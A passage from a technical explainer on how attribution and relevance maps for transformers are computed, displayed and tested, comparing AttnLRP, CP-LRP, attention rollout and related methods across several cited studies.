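The rare-word head had the highest relevance in its layer even though it spread its attention widely. Elsewhere, relevant heads tended to concentrate their attention on a single word.

To check whether the other heads were needed, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty for every open gate, so that the model learned which heads to switch off. They measured the effect in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. For English to Russian on the WMT dataset, switching off 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by 0.15. On subtitles, leaving only 4 encoder heads lowered it by 0.25. They also put gates on all 144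 heads of the WMT model, including those in the decoder, which produces the translation. Removing 86 of these heads lowered BLEU by 0.24, from 29.6.

Pruning removed the specialised heads last. With 17 encoder heads left in the subtitle model, every function was still present. The gates that determined which heads were pruned were learned without LRP, so this result supports the LRP ranking, but only for kinds of heads. Voita and colleagues did not remove heads in order of relevance. The encoder also kept learning during pruning, and some positional heads began to track grammar as others disappeared. The experiment therefore measures how few heads a model needs after adapting, which may be far fewer than the original model was using.

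### Passing relevance only through selected heads

If only a few heads contribute much to a model's output, leaving out the others might make a map cleaner. Song, Cui and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*. They looked for positional and syntactic heads in the language model BERT, using criteria similar to those of Voita and colleagues, and set the relevance of all other heads to zero. They then merged the remaining maps with gradients, as in the 2020 method.

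In their main test, they masked the highest-scoring words and measured how far the model's confidence fell, so a larger drop is better. As a control, they also kept the same number of heads at random:

| Heads used | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All heads, gradient × attention (2021) | 0.423 | 0.404 |
| Random selection | 0.432 | 0.426 |
| Positional and syntactic heads | 0.438 | 0.434 |

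Selecting heads at random gave more than half of the improvement on both datasets. A random selection is as likely to drop useful heads as useless ones, so these results do not fit well with Song and colleagues' inference that irrelevant heads disturb LRP. Choosing which heads to keep added a little more, about one standard deviation of the random results on SST-2. Keeping only the positional heads, or only the syntactic ones, worked almost equally well.

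Selecting heads by whether people can name their function is also risky. A model may rely on a head whose function nobody has recognised, and this method would remove that head from the explanation. Song and colleagues rescale the relevance of the selected heads to restore the total, so the selected heads receive credit that LRP had assigned to the rejected ones.

Ayyar and colleagues select weights instead of heads. They apply rollout to each head separately, keep only the entries far above that head's average, and add up the results. In a test on photographs of Mexican buildings that removed the highest-scoring areas first, this method scored 0.323 and ordinary rollout scored 0.345 (lower is better). A version that also uses gradients scored 0.282, ahead of AttnLRP at 0.315 and the 2020 method at 0.325. Scores varied widely between images, with standard deviations of about 0.15 to 0.19.

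Their method has to join the first head of one layer to the first head of the next, the second to the second, and so on. But the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so renumbering them would change the map without changing any of the model's predictions.

### Why the merged scores are not shares of the output

LRP divides up the output score, except for what biases and stabilisers absorb. The scores in a merged map are not shares of the output score. A row of attention rollout always adds up to 1, whether the logit is 2.5 or −7. In Sarpong and Commey's terms, merged maps lack completeness, the property that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and its value at some reference input.

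Even the proportions between words can be misleading. For example, in the 2021 method one word might reach the classification token directly, through an entry of 0.2, while another reaches it in two steps, through entries of 0.4 and 0.5. These also multiply to 0.2, so the two words look equally important. Doubling the model's last matrix doubles all logits and leaves the ranking of the classes the same. The attention maps do not change, but every gradient doubles, so the first word's score becomes 0.4 and the second's becomes 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8. LRP relevance would double for both words, so their proportions would stay the same.

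The 2020 method has the same problem despite using LRP, because it starts the relevance at 1 whatever the logit is, and only the gradients change. Its maps can still rank image patches usefully, which is what the perturbation tests measure. But a patch without colour may have been irrelevant or counted against the class.

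## From scores to a coloured picture or text

Before readers see the scores from any method, someone has to decide which output to explain, how to add up the scores and how to colour the result. These decisions can change what a map seems to show, even if the model stays the same.

### Which output the map explains

Suppose a language model has read "The keys to the cabinet" and gives "are" a logit of 7.0 and "is" a logit of 6.0. LRP can explain either logit, or the difference between them:

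| Word | Logit of "are" | Logit of "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| keys | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| to | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| the | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| cabinet | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

On the map for "are", "cabinet" is the deepest red, because a noun in that place makes any verb more likely. On the map for the difference, "keys" is the deepest red and "cabinet" is blue. Both maps are correct, but only the second explains why the model predicted the plural.

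Subtracting one map from the other is valid under the ε-rule. The forward pass has already fixed all the activations, so starting the backward pass from the difference between two scores gives the difference between their maps. Arras and colleagues explained such score differences in their test with singular and plural verbs.

A contrastive map also depends on which alternative token is chosen. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explained why language models preferred a wrong token to a right one. For each of 12 errors, they tried three other alternatives. On average, about 7.5 of the ten tokens with the highest positive relevance stayed the same, so the maps were broadly stable, but some of the highlighted words changed. Red on their maps means support for the wrong token, so a reader who takes it to mean "helpful" would read them backwards.

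One can also add logits instead of subtracting them. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts the backward pass from the sum of the five highest logits, which brings out whatever the likely answers have in common. In the example, starting from the sum of the two logits would give "cabinet" 7.0 out of 13.0 and "keys" 2.2.

### One generated token or a whole answer

A generated answer usually has several tokens, each with its own logit. Achtibat and colleagues explained only the first answer token for Flan-T5, which tends to answer directly. Mixtral wrote full sentences, so they found the tokens that made up the correct answer, computed a map for each, and added the maps together.

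Adding maps can hide a word that counted for one token and against another. It also requires deciding what to do with the answer's own tokens, which become inputs for the tokens after them. If a model writes "Warsaw" as "War" and "saw", the second piece follows almost automatically from the first, so the map for "saw" may point to "War" rather than to the passage that names the city. The logit for "saw" may still be as large as the logit for "War", so both maps could have equal weight in the sum.

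*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead examines how parts of the input influence the probability of the whole generated sequence. The logarithm of this probability is a sum with one term per token, and a nearly certain token adds almost nothing. Users can also restrict the explanation to part of the input, such as a supplied document without the question, but the resulting map cannot show that the question mattered.

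### From embedding numbers to words

When the relevances of a word's embedding numbers are added up, positive and negative values cancel. If one word's numbers have relevances of 5, −4 and 0.5, its score is 1.5. A second word with 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 scores 1.8 and appears slightly redder, although far more relevance passed through the first.

Adding absolute values would give 9.5 and 1.8. These scores no longer add up to the logit, and they preserve any large opposing values inflated by a propagation rule. The plain sum is therefore the better default for a map meant to divide up a score. For maps based on gradients alone, Arras and colleagues add up the absolute or squared derivatives. These totals are never negative, so the map has no blue even if a word counted against the answer.

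Merging word pieces raises a similar problem. Suppose "un", "watch" and "able" score −0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and the single token "dull" scores 0.5. Adding the pieces gives "unwatchable" 0.6, which ranks it above "dull", but averaging them gives 0.2, which ranks it below. Addition preserves the total relevance, but a word can score higher just because the software split it into more pieces.

Tokens can be too large as well as too small. In a programming task, Tan and colleagues found high relevance on a token that combines an opening bracket with the variable name "a", and the map cannot show which of the two mattered.

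### Colours and scales

A signed map uses different colours for positive and negative relevance, while a positive-only map leaves opposing words as blank as irrelevant ones.

Most software then divides all the scores in a map by the largest absolute score, which makes every map equally vivid. If the strongest word scores 0.02 in one review and 2 in another, both words appear in full red. Tan and colleagues scale their maps this way, so a darker word on one model's map may not have a higher score than a paler word on another's.

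The scale also determines whether weak but widespread relevance is visible. In the earlier boat example, each patch of water had a relevance of 0.003 and got 6 per cent of full colour. A square-root scale would give it about 24 per cent. Clipping gives full colour to every score above some limit. With a limit of 0.01, it would give each patch of water 30 per cent, but patches with 0.01 and 0.05 would look identical. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) shows attention maps of different models on a shared square-root scale and labels them with it, so readers can compare the panels.

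For images, the size of the patches limits the detail. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches if they are 16 pixels wide, but only 49 if they are 32 pixels wide. A map with one score per patch looks blocky when enlarged, so software often smooths it by blending neighbouring scores. If one patch scores 1 and the next scores 0, the border between them gets 0.5, and colour spreads into the patch that scored 0. The smooth edge may seem to follow an object, although the method never located one that precisely. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, found that people's judgements of image maps also depended on whether they saw masks, contour lines or heat maps.

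### When one token takes most of the relevance

Many language models place a special marker before every text, and this marker can receive so much relevance that the rest of the map fades. Suppose a transformer gives "Don't waste your money." a logit of 8.6 for "very negative", of which 8.0 goes to the start marker. The last three columns give each token's share of full colour, with a minus sign for blue:

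| Token | Relevance | Scaled to the largest score | Start marker left out | Square-root scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 8.00 | 100% | grey | 100% |
| Do | 0.04 | 0.5% | 10% | 7% |
| n't | −0.12 | −1.5% | −30% | −12% |
| waste | 0.40 | 5% | 100% | 22% |
| your | 0.02 | 0.3% | 5% | 5% |
| money | 0.16 | 2% | 40% | 14% |
| . | 0.10 | 1.3% | 25% | 11% |

If the colours are scaled to the largest score, which belongs to the marker, the sentence looks blank. Leaving the marker out makes "waste" seem to explain the verdict, although all the visible tokens together contributed only 7 per cent of the logit.

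Such markers are often attention sinks, tokens that get a lot of attention despite having little content. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98 per cent of heads. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), this keeps the model from mixing the other tokens' information too much. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so some tokens must get attention even when none has information useful to that head.

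LRP measurements also assign substantial relevance to the start marker, though high attention does not by itself imply high relevance. Arora and colleagues traced the activations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the input, using LRP rules that hold the attention weights constant. In later layers, most of the attribution went to the start marker. Tan and colleagues studied 23 errors of Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, and measured how much relevance flowed from the start marker to the position where the model makes its prediction. Relative to the other contributions, this was about 0.15 in early layers and 0.27 to 0.36 in later ones. Both results concern steps inside the model, so neither gives the marker's share of a finished map.

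Tan and colleagues also report that the marker's contribution generally shrinks in larger Qwen3 models. In their worked example, it fell from 0.145 in the smallest model to 0.041 in the largest, but the other contributions fell from 0.36 to 0.09. The marker's contribution therefore rose slightly relative to the others, and a larger model's map might be just as washed out. Explaining a difference between logits does not solve the problem either, because their maps do this and special tokens still received disproportionate relevance.

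There is good reason to leave the marker out of the colour scale. In a model that generates text, the marker is the first token and can attend only to itself, so its vectors are the same for every text. It acts much like a bias, and its relevance varies only because other tokens draw on it to different degrees. Arora and colleagues ignore it, and Tan and colleagues show special tokens in grey.

But hiding the start marker can also hide the main finding. In one mathematical error, Tan and colleagues traced the wrong preference overwhelmingly to internal biases, mainly the start marker, and very little of it to the reasoning in the prompt. Rescaling the remaining tokens to full colour would make the reasoning steps look decisive. Anyone who draws such a map should therefore state how much relevance it leaves out.

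It is also not obvious which tokens to exclude. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) excludes a fixed list of formatting markers for Llama models but keeps punctuation, because it may reflect the model's learned reasoning. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) tested three models by swapping the start marker with the token in the sixteenth position. The marker still attracted attention in its new position, but so did the token that replaced it at the start. Excluding markers by name may therefore leave in an ordinary first word that makes the other words look faint.

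Deleting the marker from the input, unlike hiding it on the map, can change how the model computes its answer. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* found that deletion removes the sink in models trained with the marker always in first place. For these models, a map made after deletion explains a different computation from the original one.

### Grids and speckles in vision transformers

Maps of vision transformers often show a grid of squares or a fine speckle of red and blue. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the checkerboard patterns of attention rollout and related methods to the methods' limited resolution.

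The speckle also arises because slopes in a network with many layers can vary erratically between neighbouring inputs, and because contributions that nearly cancel can receive large scores of opposite sign. The γ-rule dampens these scores by boosting positive contributions. Achtibat and colleagues use a version that boosts negative contributions instead when a neuron's output is negative. They apply it to the convolutional layer that first processes the image and to the feed-forward layers.

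They tested the effect on 3,200 ImageNet photographs with a standard vision transformer, using the same faithfulness score as for LLaMA 2-7b. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the ε-rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule. AttnLRP with the γ-rule scored 6.19, so the choice of attention rule mattered far less than the choice between ε and γ. The model and images were the same throughout, so much of what the γ-rule removed was probably noise from the method. But averaging away noise does not always help. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of an image, scored −0.04, no better than random.

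Achtibat and colleagues say that γ needs tuning for each model and dataset. Someone who tunes it by eye will favour tidy maps, even if some of the blue speckle was real evidence against the class.

Some scatter isn't noise, because vision transformers also have attention sinks, often on patches of plain background. *BOS Summary* (2026) recounts that researchers found unusually large vectors in these models and so added register tokens, which don't correspond to any patch. It also cites an argument that sinks hold global information that shapes the output. In *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025), four models that answer questions about images gave sink patches from their vision transformer 3 to 30 times as much attention as ordinary patches.

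A bright square in an empty sky may therefore mark a position where the model stores information about the whole picture. The map would correctly show that the model used this position, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the sky mattered. Achtibat and colleagues mention that discarding extreme attention values makes rollout maps less noisy. If those values belong to sinks, the cleaner map leaves out part of what the model does.

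Changing the propagation rule while keeping the model fixed can help tell noise from real scatter. Speckles that move or vanish when γ changes slightly are suspect. A spot that stays under several rules is more likely to reflect the model, though the rules share assumptions and so can share errors. Hiding the patch under the spot and measuring the change in the logit gives independent evidence.

### What a caption must state

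Sarpong and Commey argue that a heat map is meaningful only together with the assumptions behind it, and propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies. The caption of a single relevance map should at least state the output explained, the propagation rule, the meaning of the colours, the scaling, and how the scores were merged, including anything left out.

For a picture of "Don't waste your money." that leaves out the start marker, this caption would be sufficient: "CP-LRP scores with the ε-rule for the 'very negative' logit (8.6). Red counts for this class and blue counts against it. The colour scale is linear, with full colour at 0.40. Scores are summed over each token's embedding, and word pieces are not merged. The start marker (8.0) is not shown." A reader could then work out that "money", at 40 per cent of full red, contributed 0.16 of the 8.6.

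## Tests that remove parts of the input

Even a complete caption explains only how a map was made. To check whether the map matches the model, researchers usually remove parts of the input and see whether the output changes as expected from the map. AttnLRP has done better in some of these experiments and CP-LRP in others, partly because researchers remove words in different ways and measure different things.

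### Leave-one-out scores

The leave-one-out score of input i is

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

where f(x) is the score under explanation. A positive value means that the score falls when the input goes, so the input supported the answer. If the model is a plain weighted sum, leave-one-out scores and LRP relevance are identical. You and colleagues therefore treat leave-one-out as the reference that LRP should approximate in more complicated models. That is a demanding standard, since a word's share of a score can differ from the effect of deleting it, as in the earlier review with both "awful" and "dreadful".

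The formula also doesn't specify what "without i" means. The small attention head from the earlier example shows how much this matters. Its weights are 0.75 and 0.25, its values are 2 and 4, and its output is 2.5. An experimenter can remove the first token in at least three ways:

| What happens to the first token | Weights | Values | Output | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its value becomes zero | 0.75, 0.25 | 0, 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
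| Its whole embedding becomes zero | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| A mask hides it from attention | 0, 1 | –, 4 | 4.0 | −1.5 |

Setting only the token's value to zero leaves the attention weights unchanged, and the output falls by 1.5. CP-LRP assigns the token a relevance of 1.5 because it also holds the weights fixed. Setting the whole embedding to zero also makes the key zero if the layer has no biases, so the head attends equally to both positions. Masking the token makes the softmax give all the weight to the remaining token, whose value is larger, and the output rises by 1.5.

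The same token therefore supports the output by one test and opposes it by another. Both results are correct, because zeroing the value measures what the token's content added given where the head attended, while masking measures what the head would have output without the token.

The choice can also change which token matters more. If the query comes from the second token, zeroing that token's embedding also removes the query, and the output falls to 1.0. By this test, the second token matters three times as much as the first, whereas AttnLRP and CP-LRP both rank the first token higher.

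Instead of leaving a gap, one can average over the words that might have stood there. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token by

Aᵢ = log [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with token i unknown)]

To compute the lower probability, they try every token in the vocabulary at position i and weight each result by the model's estimate of how well that token fits the rest of the prompt. The model therefore never receives a text with a missing token. But a word that the context makes certain gets a score of zero even if the model relies on it heavily, because its only plausible replacement is itself.

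A negative score means that other tokens would have made the response more likely. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a confused answer to a prompt that began with the label "Passage". The second half of the label had a negative score, and the model's top-ranked replacement for it was the ending of "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the answer became coherent. This is a useful check of one score, but their experiments covered only seven prompts and models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The method also takes far more computation than deleting the word.

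### How much the method of removal matters in language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured this dependence in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the fifth of the tokens that a map ranked highest and removed the rest, either by deleting them or by putting in tokens from other texts. (They filtered out replacements that would give away the answer.) They then measured how much of the prediction survived:

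retained share = [s(kept tokens) − s(empty input)] / [s(full input) − s(empty input)]

where s is the model's score for its original answer.

In one illustration, a map of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". The full text scores 0.78 and an empty input scores 0.50, a difference of 0.28. Deleting all the other words gives 0.72, which keeps 79 per cent of that difference, while replacing them gives 0.61, which keeps only 39 per cent.

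A random selection of words might have an equally high retained share, so Basu and Chakraborty compared each map with 50 random selections of the same size. A map's win rate is the share of these selections that it beats, and a useless map should have a win rate of about 50 per cent. They counted a win rate above 55 per cent as positive evidence.

For attention maps, changing the method of removal moved 5 of 28 model-dataset combinations across this threshold. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its attention maps won 86.4 per cent of comparisons when parts of the input were deleted and 42.6 per cent when they were replaced. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the figures were 77.3 and 77.5 per cent.

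Such large gaps were unusual. On short texts, the median difference was 1.7 percentage points. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave higher win rates, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves a very unnatural fragment. The method of removal can reverse a test's conclusion, but it often makes little difference, and no simple correction would convert one result into the other.

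In 18 of 56 deletion tests, mostly of maps based on gradients, the win rate against random words was below 50 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations worse than random, but half of the 18 win rates were between 45 and 50 per cent, which is more accurately described as no better than random. The lowest was 29.5 per cent, for gradients in GPT-2 on e-SNLI.

These tests covered attention and gradients, not LRP, so their percentages don't measure how faithful AttnLRP or CP-LRP is. But LRP studies also remove words, so their results deserve the same caution when they rely on a single removal method.

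### Perturbation curves

Removing words one at a time misses the importance of words that can replace each other. A perturbation test removes more and more of the input, in the order given by the map, and records the output after each step. The output should fall quickly when the most relevant words are removed first, and stay high for as long as possible when the least relevant are removed first.

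Suppose a model gives "painfully dull film" a score of 4 for "negative", to which "dull" adds 3, "painfully" adds 1 and "film" adds nothing. If a map ranks the words correctly, the curves are:

| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Least relevant first | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2.75 |

The area between the curves is the difference between the averages, here 1.5. A map with the opposite order would score −1.5, and random maps would average zero. Taking the difference also reduces the influence of the unnatural inputs these tests create, since a model that fails whenever words are missing will have two low curves.

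The area depends only on how the map ranks the words. A map that gave the three words 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2 would get the same area as one that gave them 3, 1 and 0, although a reader of the first map would conclude that the words mattered about equally. A good area therefore supports the claim that one word mattered more than another, but not that it supplied three quarters of the model's score.

The areas are also in the units of the model's output, usually logits. Nobody can compare 2.5 for one model with 6.2 for another.

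### AttnLRP's results from 2024

Achtibat and colleagues used the area between the curves as their main evidence for AttnLRP. They ran LLaMA 2-7b on 4,000 film reviews from IMDB and 4,000 Wikipedia passages, and removed a token by setting its whole embedding to zero. For images, they used the vision transformer ViT-B-16 and set pixels to zero. Higher scores are better:

| Map | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | ViT-B-16, photographs |
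|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 1.54 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 1.31 |
| Gradient × attention, merged (2021) | 1.61 | 9.79 | 2.60 |
| CP-LRP with the ε-rule | 1.72 | 7.85 | 2.53 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | – | – | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 6.19 |

AttnLRP had the best score in every column. It beat CP-LRP by a large margin in the language model, but by a very small one in the vision transformer when both methods used the γ-rule. The results were similarly close in two larger vision transformers, at 7.17 against 6.97 and 6.06 against 5.99.

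Attention rollout did worse than random on text. Removing the tokens it ranked highest did less damage than removing the ones it ranked lowest. This fits Abnar and Zuidema's warning that rollout overrates early tokens in models that generate text. Gradient × Input was barely better than random, although it differs from AttnLRP only in how it treats a few operations.

Roughly half of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP on both text datasets came from the gated feed-forward layers rather than the attention rule, as the earlier comparison of rules showed. The γ-rule's large gain on photographs may be somewhat inflated, because Achtibat and colleagues used perturbation tests to choose where to apply the rule and with what γ, and a setting chosen for its score on a test tends to do well on that test. They used the same settings for CP-LRP, though, so this does not explain AttnLRP's small lead.

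### CP-LRP's closer match to leave-one-out

You and colleagues reached a less favourable verdict on AttnLRP in 2025. They used BERT, a model from 2018 without gated layers, on short reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and long ones from IMDB. They masked each token in turn, recorded the change in the logit, and correlated these changes with the scores on each map. They also measured the area between the perturbation curves:

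| Map | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Area, SST | Area, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out itself | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On the short reviews, CP-LRP's correlation with leave-one-out was more than twice as high as AttnLRP's. On the long ones, the two methods' correlations were almost the same, and neither method agreed closely with leave-one-out. You et al. suggest that words in longer texts are more correlated with each other, which would make the effect of removing one word a poor guide to its importance.

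To find which layers cause the difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP on SST, the researchers replaced AttnLRP's attention rule with CP-LRP's in only some of BERT's twelve layers. Changing the first four raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.24. Changing the last six raised it to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 from using CP-LRP in every layer. They conclude that passing relevance through the softmax does the most harm in the middle and later layers.

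The IMDB results only partly support this. The correlation peaked at 0.30, when the change covered the first seven, eight or nine layers. Changing only the last two layers lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20. CP-LRP's rule may therefore help most in the middle layers, but the evidence about the last layers conflicts.

### How both results can hold

AttnLRP's better areas on LLaMA 2 and CP-LRP's better correlation on BERT are compatible, because the experiments used different models and removed input differently. Half of AttnLRP's advantage came from gated layers, which BERT does not have. Achtibat and colleagues set embeddings to zero, while You and colleagues masked tokens, and in the small head these two operations moved the output in opposite directions.

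The measures can also disagree, since a map can predict the effect of deleting each token on its own and still be a poor guide to deleting many together. The leave-one-out map has a perfect correlation by definition, but its area score was lower than those of both LRP methods, and less than half of theirs on IMDB. For these long reviews, You and colleagues removed blocks of 16 tokens when drawing the curves but single tokens when computing correlations, which adds to the difference between the measures.

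On SST, AttnLRP was better at finding words whose removal damages the prediction. When the most relevant tokens were removed first, the average output was 0.05 for AttnLRP and 0.22 for CP-LRP. CP-LRP was better at finding words that the model can do without. When the least relevant tokens were removed first, its average output was 1.00, compared with 0.88 for AttnLRP.

The difference in area on SST between the two complete methods, 0.83 against 0.79, is too small to be strong evidence that either is better. Using CP-LRP's rule in layers 3 to 12 gave 0.95, and extending it to the first two layers lowered the area to 0.79, a change four times as large as the difference between the methods.

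It may seem odd that CP-LRP matched a test based on masking, since masking contradicts it in the small head. But that head has only two tokens, and one of them gets most of the attention. In general, masking a token with weight A and value v lowers the head's output O by

A(v − O) / (1 − A)

while CP-LRP assigns the token Av. These numbers nearly coincide when attention is spread over many tokens and most of them contribute little. With 20 equally weighted tokens, one with a value of 4 and the others with zero, the output is 0.2. Masking the token with the 4 lowers the output by 0.2, and CP-LRP also gives it 0.2. You and colleagues did find flatter attention in several of BERT's middle and later layers, which would help to explain their results on SST. This is only a possible explanation, since a single head ignores everything that later layers do with its output.

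### Evidence from larger and newer models

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its method, LTP, passes the vector that represents the predicted word backwards through the network. In attention, LTP gives half to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. In gated layers, it gives the two factors equal shares. It also uses AttnLRP's softmax rule and treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant. These choices closely follow AttnLRP's, so LTP's performance is probably some evidence about AttnLRP too.

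Jantsch and colleagues set the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and measured the probability of the correct word, then repeated the test with only those tokens left in place. Their total score is the second result minus the first, averaged over different numbers of tokens:

| Map | Factual statements | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
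| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, mean | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Gradient × Input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Plain averaged attention did almost as well as LTP on reading comprehension, where a short passage contains the answer. The gap was much larger on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Jantsch and colleagues report the same ordering in five other models, including one with 32 billion parameters.

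Jantsch and colleagues also varied how much credit LTP gives to content (the values and the ungated factor) rather than to the queries, keys and gates, which route information. Giving all the credit to content matches CP-LRP's choice, and an even split matches AttnLRP's. On factual statements, the scores for input tokens were best when content got between 50 and 70 per cent. This supports giving some credit to routing, which CP-LRP does not do. It is weaker evidence for an even split, which they chose partly because it also suited their tests on internal components.

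Like the 2024 experiments, the test replaced embeddings with zeros, so it cannot show whether AttnLRP or CP-LRP would better predict the effect of masking in a model of this size.

### Tests with a known right answer

One can avoid damaged inputs by choosing a task in which the relevant words are known in advance. The test by Arras and colleagues with singular and plural verbs is an example. It uses about 29,000 natural sentences, and a good map should highlight the verb's subject. The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens, counting only sentences that the model got right:

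| Model | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient size | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.775 | 0.688 | – | 0.775 | 0.080 |
| BERT-large | 0.641 | 0.560 | – | 0.555 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.705 | 0.738 | 0.867 | 0.592 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.779 | 0.823 | 0.885 | 0.579 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.283 | 0.241 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.885 | 0.747 | 0.614 | 0.275 | 0.241 |

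ALTI-Logit, a related method, holds the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, and does not trace the feed-forward layers' contributions back to earlier tokens. It was clearly the best method on GPT-2 but clearly worse than AttnLRP on Llama. This held for both the smaller and the larger model in each family, so it is unlikely to be chance. Validating a method on one family therefore does not show that it works as well on another.

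The BERT results also complicate the comparison by You and colleagues. AttnLRP beat CP-LRP on this task in both versions of BERT, but CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out on short film reviews. The model family alone cannot explain this disagreement, so the task or the measure must also matter.

The known answer comes from grammar, though, and the model may have used something else. In "Several keys to the cabinet are", the word "several" also shows that the verb must be plural. If the model relied on it, a faithful map would highlight "several" and might score lower as a result. The test therefore measures partly faithfulness and partly plausibility, as do tests that check whether a map highlights the answer to a question. Synthetic tasks allow more control over such cues, and Arras and colleagues recommend them as a complement.

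Arras and colleagues also measured how much of the positive relevance, shown in red, fell on the subject. In Llama-3.2-1B, the subject was usually among the reddest words, but it received only 39 per cent of the positive relevance from AttnLRP and 22 per cent from CP-LRP. Another measure treated every positive token as part of the subject and every other token as outside it. AttnLRP's signs were right for 38 per cent of tokens, while random signs were right for 50 per cent. Arras and colleagues conclude that this measure rests on a bad assumption, and a reader who takes every red word for a deciding cue makes the same one.

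### Scrambling the model's weights

A faithful map should also change when the model does. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and comparing the maps before and after. Some methods' maps hardly changed when the upper layers became random, so those maps cannot explain what the upper layers had learned. One of these methods was Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass.

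LRP's z⁺-rule has the same fault, as mentioned earlier. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf proved this under certain conditions on the network's weights, and an example with two neurons per layer shows why. Suppose each neuron passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40 per cent to the other one. The table follows one unit of relevance that starts at either neuron, first with these shares and then with shares of 150 and −50 per cent, which the ε-rule allows:

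| | Positive shares, start (1, 0) | Positive shares, start (0, 1) | Signed shares, start (1, 0) | Signed shares, start (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 layer | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| After 2 layers | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 | 2.5, −1.5 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| After 3 layers | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 | 4.5, −3.5 | −3.5, 4.5 |

With positive shares, the two starting points become almost indistinguishable after three layers, so it no longer matters which output the user wanted to explain. With signed shares, the difference between them grows, which is how near-cancellation produces noisy maps. The γ-rule falls between these two cases.

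Skip connections slow the loss but don't prevent it. If half of the relevance bypasses each layer in this example, each layer preserves 60 per cent of the difference between the starting points instead of 20 per cent. After twelve layers, about 0.2 per cent of the difference is left.

Arras, Osman and Samek defended the z⁺-rule with the object-finding test described earlier. In 2023, Binder and colleagues criticised the randomisation test itself. Scrambling only the upper layers leaves the activations below unchanged, and strong activations tend to stay influential whatever the upper weights are, so some similarity between the maps before and after scrambling doesn't show a fault in the method. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps pass the test easily.

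This criticism limits what the test can prove, but does not rescue a rule whose maps are the same for every answer. For transformers, the consequences depend on the method:

- **AttnLRP and CP-LRP in language models** use the ε-rule, so the proof does not apply to them.
- **The γ-rule in vision transformers** is closer to the affected case. Achtibat and colleagues used small values, 0.25 in the convolutional layer and 0.05 in the feed-forward layers, which leave most negative evidence in place. Larger values in many layers would be riskier.
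- **LRP with the z⁺-rule throughout** is directly affected. This agrees with its poor results in the 2020 perturbation tests by Chefer and colleagues.
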